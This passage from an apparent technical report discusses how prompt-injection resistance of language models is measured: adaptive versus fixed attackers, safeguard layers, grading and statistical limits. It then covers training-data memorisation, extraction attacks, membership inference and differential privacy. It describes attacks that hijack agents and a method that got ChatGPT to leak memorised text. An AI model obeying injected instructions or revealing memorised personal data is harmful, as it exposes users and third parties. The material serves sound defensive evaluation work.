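The coding and computer-use tests behind the February figures differed in more than the interface. They had different scenarios, and although both attackers came from Shade, Anthropic had asked Gray Swan for a stronger one for computer use. The results therefore don't show that a model is safe in code and unsafe on a screen. VentureBeat, a technology news site, described the figures as the result of moving the same attack from one interface to the other, but the system card doesn't support that description.

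Anthropic improved its computer-use attacker because Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had reached a 0% attack success rate against the earlier one, so the test could no longer show progress. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking also stayed at 0% against the earlier attacker, but its rate rose to 78.6% against the improved one. That increase is as large as the difference between coding and computer use, so the February comparison is weak evidence about interfaces.

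The tests for Opus 5, published in July, weaken it further. The table gives the results with extended thinking and without safeguards.

| Interface | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Shade, tuned on earlier models | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Graphical computer use | Shade, tuned directly on the test scenarios | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
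| Browser | Attacks from professional red-teamers | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |

Which interface is most vulnerable depends on whether attack success is measured per scenario or per attempt. Per scenario, coding now has the highest rate, at 33%, and graphical computer use, which did so badly in February, has the lowest, at 7%. Per attempt, the browser has the highest rate, and coding and graphical computer use are level.

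In coding, attacks succeeded in none of the scenarios for Opus 4.6 and in 13 of 40 for Opus 5, but this doesn't show that the newer model is easier to trick, because the attacker may have improved since February. In the July version of the test, Shade had practised on a set of earlier models before attacking the new ones. Opus 4.6 isn't in the July table, so the table can't show how the two models compare against the same attacker.

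To measure the effect of the interface alone, testers would need to keep the task, hostile text, data and number of attempts the same, and change only whether the model reads through a tool or from a screen. With the email assistant, they could do this by having it fetch a message through the mail system in one run and read the same message in an open mail program in the other. The screen version may let the model take more actions, so testers would also need to match the actions available in each run.

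### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Shade is an adaptive attacker, which means it changes its attacks in response to results. According to Anthropic, it combines automated search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and ideas from people. A fixed test replays a stored set of attacks. Fixed tests take fewer resources and use the same attacks on every model, but a model may do well on familiar attacks and fail on new ones. Anthropic calls relying on fixed tests a common pitfall.

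Gray Swan's benchmarks are fixed tests with unusually good attacks. Gray Swan developed the older one, Agent Red Teaming, with the UK AI Security Institute. Thousands of expert red-teamers competed to trick frontier models, and Gray Swan kept attacks that had worked on several of them. Against Opus 4.6, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 14.8% of the time without extended thinking and 21.7% with it. This was odd, because extended thinking had made earlier Claude models more resistant and did not make Opus 4.6 less resistant in Anthropic's other tests. Anthropic couldn't look at the failures to find out why, because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios secret so that developers can't train on them. The difference could plausibly be due to chance, since the benchmark has only 19 scenarios.

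Anthropic has since stopped reporting that benchmark because its models had nearly reached the maximum score. The July card uses a newer one, Indirect Prompt Injection, which Gray Swan built with the British institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several developers. It has 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios, including coding, tool use and graphical computer use. The attacks are meant to make an agent do something irreversible, such as sending out private data, destroying data or transferring money.

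A single attempt succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0%. The figures for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. If the 28 scenarios count equally, 2.0% is about half of one scenario, so the remaining weakness may again lie in one or two of them.

A fixed set also gives repeated attempts a different meaning, because nothing is learned between them. If m stored attacks apply to a scenario and c of them work, an attacker who picks k different ones at random succeeds with probability

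1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attacks from m. Spread evenly, Gray Swan's attacks would come to about 40 per scenario. If one of the 40 works, the chance is 2.5% for one attempt and 37.5% for 15. If a developer then trains the model to resist that one attack, the chance drops to zero, even if a small variation would still work. An adaptive attacker would try the variation.

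Adaptive tests, by contrast, probably overstate how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. Anthropic describes its own as deliberately permissive, since the attacker practises on the test scenarios and has many tries at each. A real attacker seldom knows how a company has set up its assistant, and repeated failures may give the attack away. The adaptive rate still isn't an upper limit, because a better attacker may appear, as one did for computer use in February.

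### Results with and without safeguards

When Claude Opus 4.8 came out in May 2026, VentureBeat reported that browser attacks had hijacked it 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. The July card repeats the result for comparison. With extended thinking and no safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, and 81 of the 129 browser scenarios had at least one success. With a set of safeguards called auto mode, one of the 1,290 attempts (ten per scenario) succeeded, or 0.08%.

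Auto mode has two layers. Probes inspect the content that tools bring in and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. A separate classifier checks the actions the model is about to take and blocks dangerous ones. In the formula for a leak, the probes mainly lower the third factor, the chance that the model gives up the data, and the classifier lowers the fourth, the chance that the data reaches the wrong person. An attack has to get past both layers. Anthropic says the layers fail independently. If so, and if each missed 5% of attacks, 0.25% would get past both, compared with 5% if both layers missed the same attacks.

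Neither figure describes every customer. The tests ran in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which always uses the probes, so no user faces the 31.5% rate. Customers who have not turned on auto mode have the probes but not the classifier, and Anthropic's browser test does not cover that combination. In the other two tests, which added only probes, the share of successful attempts against Opus 4.8 fell from 7.03% to 2.09% in coding, but only from 7.14% to 5.11% in computer use.

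In that computer-use test, the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from seven to eight. The probes are unlikely to have helped the attacker, and with only 14 scenarios, one unlucky run moves the result by seven percentage points.

The attack success rate also leaves out the false alarms that safeguards raise. In February, Anthropic compared its older and newer safeguards on 389 browser scenarios. Without extended thinking, Opus 4.6 failed in 0.26% of scenarios with the older safeguards and 0.77% with the newer ones, or roughly one scenario versus three. The older set was better by attack success rate alone, but Anthropic adopted the newer one because it raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real use. This choice seems right because the difference in failures is small and people quickly learn to click past warnings.

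### What zero out of 129 allows

Opus 5 had no failures at all in the browser test with auto mode on. The result is good, but 129 scenarios can't establish that the true rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations that matter, and the true rate per scenario were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^129. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

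At 95% confidence, the browser result is compatible with any rate up to about 2.3%. When no scenario fails, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of scenarios. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of scenarios fail, a company would need about 300 scenarios without a failure, and for 0.1% about 3,000. The February coding result is weaker by this measure. If that test used 40 scenarios, as the July version did, zero failures would be compatible with a rate of up to 7.2%.

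Ten attacks on the same web task have a lot in common, so the later ones add much less information than attacks on new tasks would. Counting the 1,290 attempts instead of the 129 scenarios would therefore wrongly shrink the limit to about 0.23%.

Without safeguards, Opus 5 failed in 11 scenarios and Opus 4.8 in 81, which is strong evidence that the models differ. With auto mode, Opus 5 failed in none and Opus 4.8 in one, which is no evidence of a difference. The results without safeguards are therefore better for judging the models themselves, and those with auto mode for judging the product.

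Anthropic chose the 129 scenarios so that the model would always see the attack, which means they aren't a random sample either. Ordinary browsing involves few attacks, so the rate per working day should be much lower. On the other hand, the set can't include tricks that its designers never thought of. The 2.3% figure accounts for chance, but not for the rarity of attacks in ordinary use or for the missing tricks.

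By contrast, a public challenge that Willison describes tested one scenario many times. Its organiser invited people to email an agent running on Opus 4.6 and extract a secret from it. The agent's instructions told it never to reveal credentials or run commands in response to anything in an email. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts, although the volume of email got the agent's Google account suspended. If the attempts are treated as independent, the upper limit on the success rate for that mailbox is 0.05% per attempt. But this result covers only one scenario, and another agent with more tools or looser instructions might fail on the first day. Willison took the result as a sign that developers' training is making these attacks much harder, but still advised against using such a system where an attack could cause irreversible damage.

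### Graders and denominators

Someone or something has to decide whether each attack worked, and errors in that decision matter most when the true rate is low. If a grader recognises a share r of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures as successes, the measured rate is

measured rate = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose a grader correctly flags 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 1% of failed ones. If half of all attacks work, the measured success rate is 45.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. If 0.5% work, the measured rate is about 1.4%, and more than two thirds of the flagged attacks actually failed. Two models with true rates of 0.5% and 0.1% would have measured rates of about 1.4% and 1.1%, nearly hiding the fivefold difference between them.

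Anthropic's browser test reduces this problem by using a program in each environment to check whether the attacker achieved their goal. This works when the goal is a definite event, such as an email arriving at a particular address. Checking whether a summary revealed too much about someone's health is harder to program.

Claude Opus 4.5's reported attack success rate fell after regrading and a change of scope. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives its rates on Gray Swan's older benchmark as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a rate of 16.5% for 100 attempts for the same model on the benchmark of the same name. By then, Anthropic and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors, and Anthropic had stopped including direct injections, in which the user is the attacker. Differences in the thinking setting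 may also have contributed to the drop.

The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In the February browser test, Anthropic counted only the attacks that the model viewed. Suppose testers plant hostile text in 100 emails, the assistant opens 60, and six attacks succeed. The rate is 10% of the emails it opened but 6% of those planted. Counting all the planted emails would make an assistant look safer if it was bad at navigating a mailbox. But a company that wants to know how often a hostile email will cause harm needs the 6% figure.

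### Why rates from different tests cannot form a ranking

The browser attack success rates for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 come from different tests, so they don't show whether the newer model is weaker. In February, Opus 4.6 failed in 2.06% of 389 scenarios against an automated attacker, with extended thinking and no safeguards. Opus 4.8 failed in 81 of 129 selected scenarios (63%) against attacks from professional red-teamers.

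Changes like this affect the measured success rate even when the model is the same and its safeguards are similar. In an earlier test of Opus 4.5 with the improved browser safeguards of the time, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment, and 1.4% of attacks succeeded. In a February test with the safeguards that accompanied the model's release, which used more environments but allowed ten attempts in each, the rate was 0.21%.

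Attack success rates are even harder to compare between companies. GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on OpenAI's own test of prompt injection, where a higher score means more resistance. The blogger Mowshowitz complains in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI doesn't describe exactly what the test measures, and considers the 99.8% an earlier model scored too high for a realistic test. On Gray Swan's newer benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.5 20.8% of the time. Both results can be correct, because the tests differ. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's test uses known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and other applications, and gives a single score. The 3.7% failure rate this score implies is therefore not evidence that GPT-5.5 is as resistant as Opus 5, whose rate in the browser was 3.70%.

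Attack success rates are comparable when the scenarios, attacks, number of attempts, safeguards and grader are the same. Gray Swan's newer benchmark comes closest to meeting these conditions. Within 15 attempts, Anthropic's Opus 5 failed 2.0% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0% for the most capable version of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's models ran without additional safeguards, while the others ran as their makers offer them to the public, possibly with safeguards. Any such safeguards would favour Anthropic's competitors, so they can't explain the competitors' higher rates. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't belong in the comparison because contestants had developed some of the attacks against it.

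A fair comparison of models on one task doesn't establish how they rank on others. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, succeeded almost three times as often as attacks on Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, at 5.9%, and about four times as often in graphical computer use. But in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, Sonnet 5 did better, with 0.93% of attempts succeeding compared with 3.70% for Opus 5. Claude Mythos 5 nearly matched Opus 5 on the benchmark, at 2.6%, but 29.7% of browser attempts against it succeeded. A company choosing a model for the email assistant would do better to test each candidate in its own set-up than to rely on an overall ranking.

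### Later models and pasted text

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model, released in September 2026, as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), citing the same announcement, reports that it tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for the lowest attack success rate of any model tested on Gray Swan's benchmark. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model released in October, came close to Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that it did less well than Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, where most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use. The February suspicion about graphical interfaces may therefore hold for some models.

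Some figures for newer models look like attack success rates but measure how many user requests the safeguards block. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. A block rate can fall because the safeguards stop fewer harmless requests or because they miss more harmful ones, and it doesn't show whether an instruction hidden in an email would get through.

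Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that the model performed similarly to Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection evaluation reported, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own prompts. The second finding is the most useful one for the email assistant. Digital Matters attributes the difference to where the text appears. An email that a tool fetches arrives under the tool's role tag. When an employee pastes the same email into the chat and asks for a summary, the email and the request both arrive under the user's tag, and the model has only the wording to tell them apart.

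Digital Matters found no figure for this decline, so its importance for a particular company is uncertain. But the benchmarks on which Opus 5.5 did so well place hostile text in material that tools fetch, so more attempts on them would not have revealed the problem. Testers of the email assistant can cover it by running each hostile email twice, once as a message the assistant fetches and once as text an employee pastes, and reporting the two rates separately.

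## Personal and confidential data learned in training

The email assistant in the previous tests could leak only what it fetched or what someone pasted into it. A model can also reveal text from its training data, even without access to a mailbox, document search or tools. Suppose the company trains the assistant's model further on ten years of staff emails so that its drafts sound like the company's own. If one of those emails contained the salary list, the model's weights may hold a copy, and deleting the email won't remove it from them.

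### How text ends up in the weights

During training, software runs the network on a passage, checks what probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to make those tokens more likely. The quantity it tries to reduce, called the loss, is

loss = −log P(actual next token | the tokens before it)

added up over all the training data. As Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, the ideal solution to this task would be to memorise what follows every passage. For most text the network has no need to, because general patterns of grammar and subject matter predict the next word well enough. But no general pattern predicts the last six digits of a phone number. The network can reduce its loss on those only by storing them in some form.

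Researchers measure memorisation by giving a model the beginning of a training passage and calculating how likely it is to produce the rest. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the remaining tokens. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that assigns each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, and so has a 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, chance of producing all 50. At the same 90% per token, a six-token phone number would come out 53% of the time. Software that always picks the most likely token, instead of drawing at random, would produce both every time. A tester therefore needs to know how the product picks its tokens before concluding that a leak is rare.

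A developer can test for memorisation by prompting the model with text from its training data. An outsider usually doesn't have that data and has to find prompts that work without it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) calls what the developer can find "discoverable" memorisation and what the outsider can get "extractable" memorisation. Early studies found far more discoverable than extractable memorisation, mostly because attackers had no efficient way to recognise the training text they were already getting out of models.

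### Repetition, model size and the matching prompt

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-Neo, a family of four open models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte dataset. The researchers prompted a model with passages from the Pile, leaving off the last 50 tokens of each, and counted how often it produced those tokens exactly.

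The models seldom reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the Pile. The share they reproduced rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies, which ranged up to about 900. Each copy pushes the weights in the same direction again, which strengthens the model's memory of the text. A larger network can also store more details, so a model ten times as large reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages. To check that the larger models weren't just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different data. It completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

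The largest model also completed more passages when the prompt matched more of the preceding training text, rising from 33% with 50 tokens to 65% with 450. A short phrase such as "please call me on" can continue in millions of ways, and including the whole letter that came before it may narrow these to one.

These percentages don't describe the Pile as a whole, because the researchers deliberately chose many repeated passages. The 6-billion-parameter model memorised at least 1% of its training data.

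Later work also finds that larger models reproduce more training text, but not all of that text is memorised. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters again reproduced less text than one with 3 billion. Recall was strongest near the start of repeated excerpts, so testers who begin every prompt in the middle of a document will miss some of what the model has stored. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) separates memorised text from text that a model could have predicted anyway. Larger models reproduced more of both, but a smaller share of what they reproduced was memorised. For names four tokens long, up to 90% of successful completions didn't count as memorised.

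The tester's prompt can cause the same confusion. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites an argument that hints in the prompt inflate estimates of memorisation. For example, if a prompt contains someone's email address, the model may infer the person's name from it. A careful test of the email assistant would therefore include invented employees as a comparison. If the model produces their salaries as often as those of real staff, its answers are guesses.

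### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

A large language model can memorise a small number of passages, with extremely low loss on each, even if its average loss is only slightly lower on its training data than on new text. When Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues began their work on GPT-2, many people associated memorisation with overfitting, where this gap is large, so they assumed that large models didn't memorise individual documents. GPT-2's loss was only about 10% lower on its training data.

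The researchers had the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 generate 600,000 samples. They then looked for text that was more predictable to GPT-2 than a smaller model or a file-compression program would suggest, and picked 1,800 candidates to check by hand. With OpenAI's help, they confirmed that 604 came word for word from the training data. Of these, 46 were non-news text that named individuals, and 16 contained private individuals' contact details. One contained the usernames of six people in a chat that appeared in a single training document. The total is a loose lower bound, since they examined only 0.3% of the samples.

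They also found a web page that listed certain links many times. GPT-2 reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times on the page, while the smallest version of the model reproduced none without extra help. OpenAI had removed duplicate documents from the training data, but this doesn't catch repetition within one document or passages that recur in documents that otherwise differ. Such passages are common in company email. If each reply quotes everything before it, a salary mentioned in the first message of a twenty-message thread appears in all twenty messages, no two of which are identical.

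Nasr and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models and automatically searched the training data for matches of at least 50 tokens. Between 0.16% and 1.44% of the output was memorised, and each model produced hundreds of thousands to millions of different memorised 50-token sequences.

ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, at first seemed much safer. Only 0.02% of its output matched the nine terabytes of web text that the researchers had collected as a stand-in for OpenAI's secret training data. Then they found a way to make the model stop responding in its chat style, and the rate rose about 150-fold. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 different training passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They checked 15,000 outputs for personal data and confirmed it in 16.9% of them.

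Training ChatGPT to behave like an assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing it. The researchers reported the flaw to OpenAI 90 days before publishing, and the attack didn't work on the other commercial models they tried, so the 16.9% can't be taken as a rate for today's products. The result still matters to testers because a company that had tested ChatGPT with ordinary prompts would have wrongly concluded that the model's weights held almost no memorised text.

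### Books from newer models

Much of the recent evidence concerns books, because authors and publishers are suing AI companies over copyright. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers had used for training. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and calculated the chance that the model would continue the text exactly. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. It produced a nearly perfect copy of the rest of the Harry Potter novel when given the opening words.

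An average over all 200 books would have hidden this. Averages have the same drawback for personal data. A company may learn that its model reproduces 0.1% of its training records, but an employee can't tell from that figure whether the model reproduces theirs.

Commercial products add refusals and output filters. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four such products between August and September 2025. The table gives the best result for the first Harry Potter novel, counting only passages of at least 100 words that match the book nearly exactly.

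| Model | Share of the novel recovered | Longest passage | Jailbreak needed | Cost of continuing the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | Yes | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models, because the settings differed for each one. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but it refused inconsistently, and the researchers recovered more text when they tried each chapter separately and repeated refused requests. Most runs on other books recovered 10% or less. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and recovered none of it.

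Newer models have since replaced all four. The developers heard about the method in September 2025, and it still worked on some of the systems 90 days later.

The experiments show that a widely used product can reveal a great deal of memorised text despite its safeguards. They are weaker evidence about an ordinary person's data, because famous novels and quotations from them appear all over the web, whereas a salary list might appear once. On the other hand, the 100-word minimum makes sense for copyright but would miss almost any privacy failure, giving a score of zero to a model that revealed a patient's name and diagnosis.

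In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a document search, which gives the model other text to work from, reduces exposure of memorized passages. They used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For 50,000 passages of web text, they calculated the probability of each ending with no added document, with a relevant one and with an irrelevant one. Added documents lowered the number of exposed passages overall. But many remained exposed in all three conditions, especially when the prompt matched a long stretch of the passage, and a few became exposed only when a document was present.

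Satvaty and colleagues counted a 32-token ending as exposed if its log-probability was above −16, or roughly one chance in nine million. The passages that changed status when a document was added were near this threshold, so the model would almost never produce them in practice. The strongly memorised passages, which matter most for a real leak, hardly changed. A company can't rely on document search to keep the model's training data private, and it should test the model both alone and with the documents the product normally supplies.

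### Membership inference

An attacker can sometimes learn private information by finding out that a record was in the training data, without recovering any of its text. If a hospital trains a model only on letters to patients with HIV, anyone who can show that a particular letter was included learns the recipient's diagnosis. Membership inference uses the model's behaviour, usually how well it predicts a record, to work out whether that record was in the training data.

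An attack of this kind gives each record a score and calls it a member of the training data if the score is above some threshold. Two rates describe the result:

true positive rate = members correctly flagged / all members

false positive rate = non-members wrongly flagged / all non-members

Suppose an attacker scores 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, then flags the 300 members and 100 non-members that score above a threshold. The true positive rate is 30% and the false positive rate is 10%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises performance over all thresholds, and equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

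In this example, three quarters of the flagged records are members, but only because half of all the records were. If one in 100 of the people an attacker asks about was in the data, about 3% of the flags would be correct at the same true and false positive rates. A low false positive rate therefore matters more than a high AUC for identifying individuals.

Membership inference attacks on large language models have often performed close to guessing. One reason is that developers typically use each document only once or a few times among billions, so any single document has little effect on the model. Another is that the strongest attacks need many comparison models, which are expensive to train, so researchers used weaker methods. Some studies reported an AUC of about 0.8, but their non-members were documents published after the model's training ended. An attack can do well on such a test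 by telling new documents from old ones, regardless of what the model has memorised.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran the stronger test, training more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. For each attack they used 128 comparison models, each trained on a random half of the same pool of documents, so any given document was in the training data of about half of them. The attack checked whether the target model's loss on the document was more like that of the comparison models trained on it or that of the others.

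With a normal amount of data and a single pass over it, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Extra passes made the attack more successful. One model reached 0.744 after two passes over half the data, compared with 0.620 after one pass over all of it, and another reached 0.797 after ten passes. The risk rose with model size when the researchers kept the dataset the same, but it didn't rise consistently when they increased the data along with the model.

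Earlier results were therefore weak partly because of the attacks and partly because of how developers train large models. The models tested were small by current standards, and a result for a 1-billion-parameter model may not carry over to one many times larger. The outcome for an individual document could also change with the order of the training data, so a single positive result is poor evidence that a particular person's record was included.

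Membership inference and extraction also identified different documents. Of the 1,000 documents that the membership inference attack rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. Yet extracting even the easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A model can pass an extraction test and still reveal whose data it was trained on, so a company needs to run both tests if that information is sensitive.

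### Fine-tuning on company records

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, has most of the conditions that increase memorisation. The dataset is small, so each record has more influence, and developers often train on it several times. Company records also contain repeated text, such as quoted replies, signatures and standard letters. In *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues report that a group of researchers who met in November 2025 judged, without measuring it, that fine-tuning on private data may leak more about individuals because the dataset is smaller.

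Standard letters add a risk that web-scale studies don't capture. An outsider rarely knows the 450 tokens before a secret, but an employee who has received a pay letter knows the wording of everyone else's and can write a long matching prompt by changing the name.

The best-known measurements of personal data leaking after fine-tuning use small models and public substitutes for company records. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on court cases, health-care reviews and emails from the energy company Enron. Their attacks recovered up to ten times as many pieces of personal data as earlier attacks, so the leak rate depends heavily on the attacker, as it did for prompt injection.

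Membership inference findings are less dramatic. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.57 to 0.72 in one set of results. The attack with the highest AUC found 30% of members at a false positive rate of 10%, the same rates as in the invented example above, and 5.3% at a false positive rate of 1%. Hayes and colleagues reached similar figures for web-scale training, but with an attack that took much more compute, so the similarity doesn't mean that fine-tuning is hardly riskier.

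No comparable public measurement covers a current large model fine-tuned on a real company's mailboxes. A company that plans to do this has to run its own test, and one good way is to plant canaries, invented records that exist nowhere else. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list canary tests among the defences for the training stage. Suppose testers add a letter containing a made-up six-digit staff number. After training, they rank all one million possible numbers by how likely the model finds each one in that letter. A published measure called exposure is

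exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

If the planted number ranks first, its exposure is about 20. If the model hasn't memorised it, it will probably rank near the middle, with an exposure of around 1. The testers can also plant some canaries once and others five or twenty times to find out how much repetition the training set can safely contain.

The result matters more for a fine-tuned model than for a document search. A search system can check an employee's permissions before opening the salary list, but a model's weights have no access controls, so a model fine-tuned on the list could reveal it to any employee who uses the model.

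### What to remove before training

Of these measures, only leaving a record out of the training data guarantees that the model can't memorise it. The company wants the assistant to write in the company's style, and a few thousand ordinary sent messages may well be enough for that. It doesn't need to include payroll, medical correspondence or disciplinary cases. If employees need facts from those files, the assistant can look them up, subject to access rights.

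Removing duplicates takes little effort and is worth doing, but the evidence that it reduces memorisation is mixed. Lee and colleagues reported in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) that it made models emit memorised text about ten times less often. Nasr and colleagues found no such benefit in Pythia, a family of open models with ordinary and deduplicated versions. Memorised text made up 0.55% of the output of the ordinary 6.9-billion-parameter model and 0.60% of the output of the deduplicated one. A likely reason is that Pythia's developers kept the length of training the same, so the deduplicated model went over nearly half of its smaller dataset a second time. Anyone deduplicating a company's email should therefore shorten the training to match the smaller dataset, and search for repeated passages within threads as well as repeated messages.

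Filters can remove names, phone numbers and other identifiers from training data, but not all of them. People write email addresses in forms that fixed patterns miss, so Nasr and colleagues also needed a language model to find personal data in ChatGPT's output. Fixed patterns have the same problem with training data. A sentence can also identify someone without naming them, for example by mentioning the only payroll clerk on sick leave in March. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues therefore regard filtering as a first line of defence that will always miss some private data.

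Knowing where the data came from makes cleaning easier. Many of the sensitive passages in GPT-2 came from sites known for hosting such material. One of them, the text-sharing site Pastebin, was the twelfth most common source in the training data. A developer with good records of where its data came from can drop a source like that. Similarly, the developer of the email assistant could exclude the human resources mailboxes before filtering individual messages.

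### Deletion after training

A company also needs to know the provenance of its training data to answer a deletion request. If a former employee asks it to erase their data, someone has to know which training sets contained that data and which models were trained on them. Deleting the original data and removing it from the training set protects only future models. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues found that GPT-2 reproduced text that had since disappeared from the websites it came from, so the model had unintentionally archived that text.

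The company can retrain without the record, which is practical for a small fine-tuned model but very expensive for a large one trained from scratch. It can block the text with an output filter, which leaves the weights unchanged. Or it can try machine unlearning, which adjusts the weights to suppress particular data. Even if the text no longer appears in a test after unlearning, the model may still contain it. The first measurement of ChatGPT showed that such a test is weak evidence. It is therefore better not to train on information that people may ask to have erased. A supplier that trains on its users' conversations can take that choice away from those users.

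### Differential privacy

Filters and deduplication reduce memorisation by an amount that nobody can state in advance. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the trained model. A training procedure M satisfies it if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible results. M(D) is the model that comes out of training on D. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models, and Pr is the probability over those choices. S could be, for example, all the models that complete a sentence with Maria's correct salary. The formula then limits how much more likely such a model becomes when Maria's record is in the data.

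That limit is e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and developers choose ε (epsilon). Including the record can multiply the probability by at most about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, and by at most about 7.4 at ε = 2. Developers set δ (delta), a small extra allowance, far below one divided by the number of records. If both ε and δ were zero, the model couldn't learn anything from the data.

The same formula limits membership inference. If S is the set of models for which an attacker would flag the record, then

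true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

At ε = 2 and a false positive rate of 1%, no attack can find more than about 7.4% of members, whatever its method or computing power. Testing with the attacks described above cannot provide that guarantee, because a better attack may be developed later.

The usual method of differentially private training calculates separately how each record would change the model's weights. It caps the size of each change to limit that record's influence, then adds random noise to the total to hide most of what remains. Common patterns survive because thousands of records change the weights in similar ways. Rare facts are lost, including harmless ones that users might want.

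Google's VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter open-weight model released in September 2025, shows how much ability a model can lose when it is trained with differential privacy. Google trained it from scratch with ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. When Google prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of passages from the training data, it detected no memorisation. But VaultGemma scored about 11% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with about 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size that Google trained without differential privacy. Google judged VaultGemma roughly as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Few companies would accept that level of performance in an assistant. They can instead apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning, which keeps the original model's general abilities but protects only the fine-tuning data.

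The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. VaultGemma's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a fact that occurs in many sequences has much less protection. In the simplest case, where δ is zero, a fact that occurs in ten sequences has an ε of 20 instead of 2, and e^20 is about 485 million, which is too large to be a useful limit. Lukas and colleagues saw a related problem in fine-tuned models, where about 3% of the personal data still leaked with differential privacy applied to each sentence.

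If the email assistant were trained with differential privacy applied to each message, a salary discussed in twenty messages would get little protection. Protecting everything about one employee would be better, but someone would first have to find it all, and most emails concern several people. The researchers at the 2025 seminar regarded this choice between protecting messages and protecting people as one reason language models are hard to audit. The weaker protection for repeated information is also another reason to remove duplicates before training, even with differential privacy.

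### When test results become legal evidence

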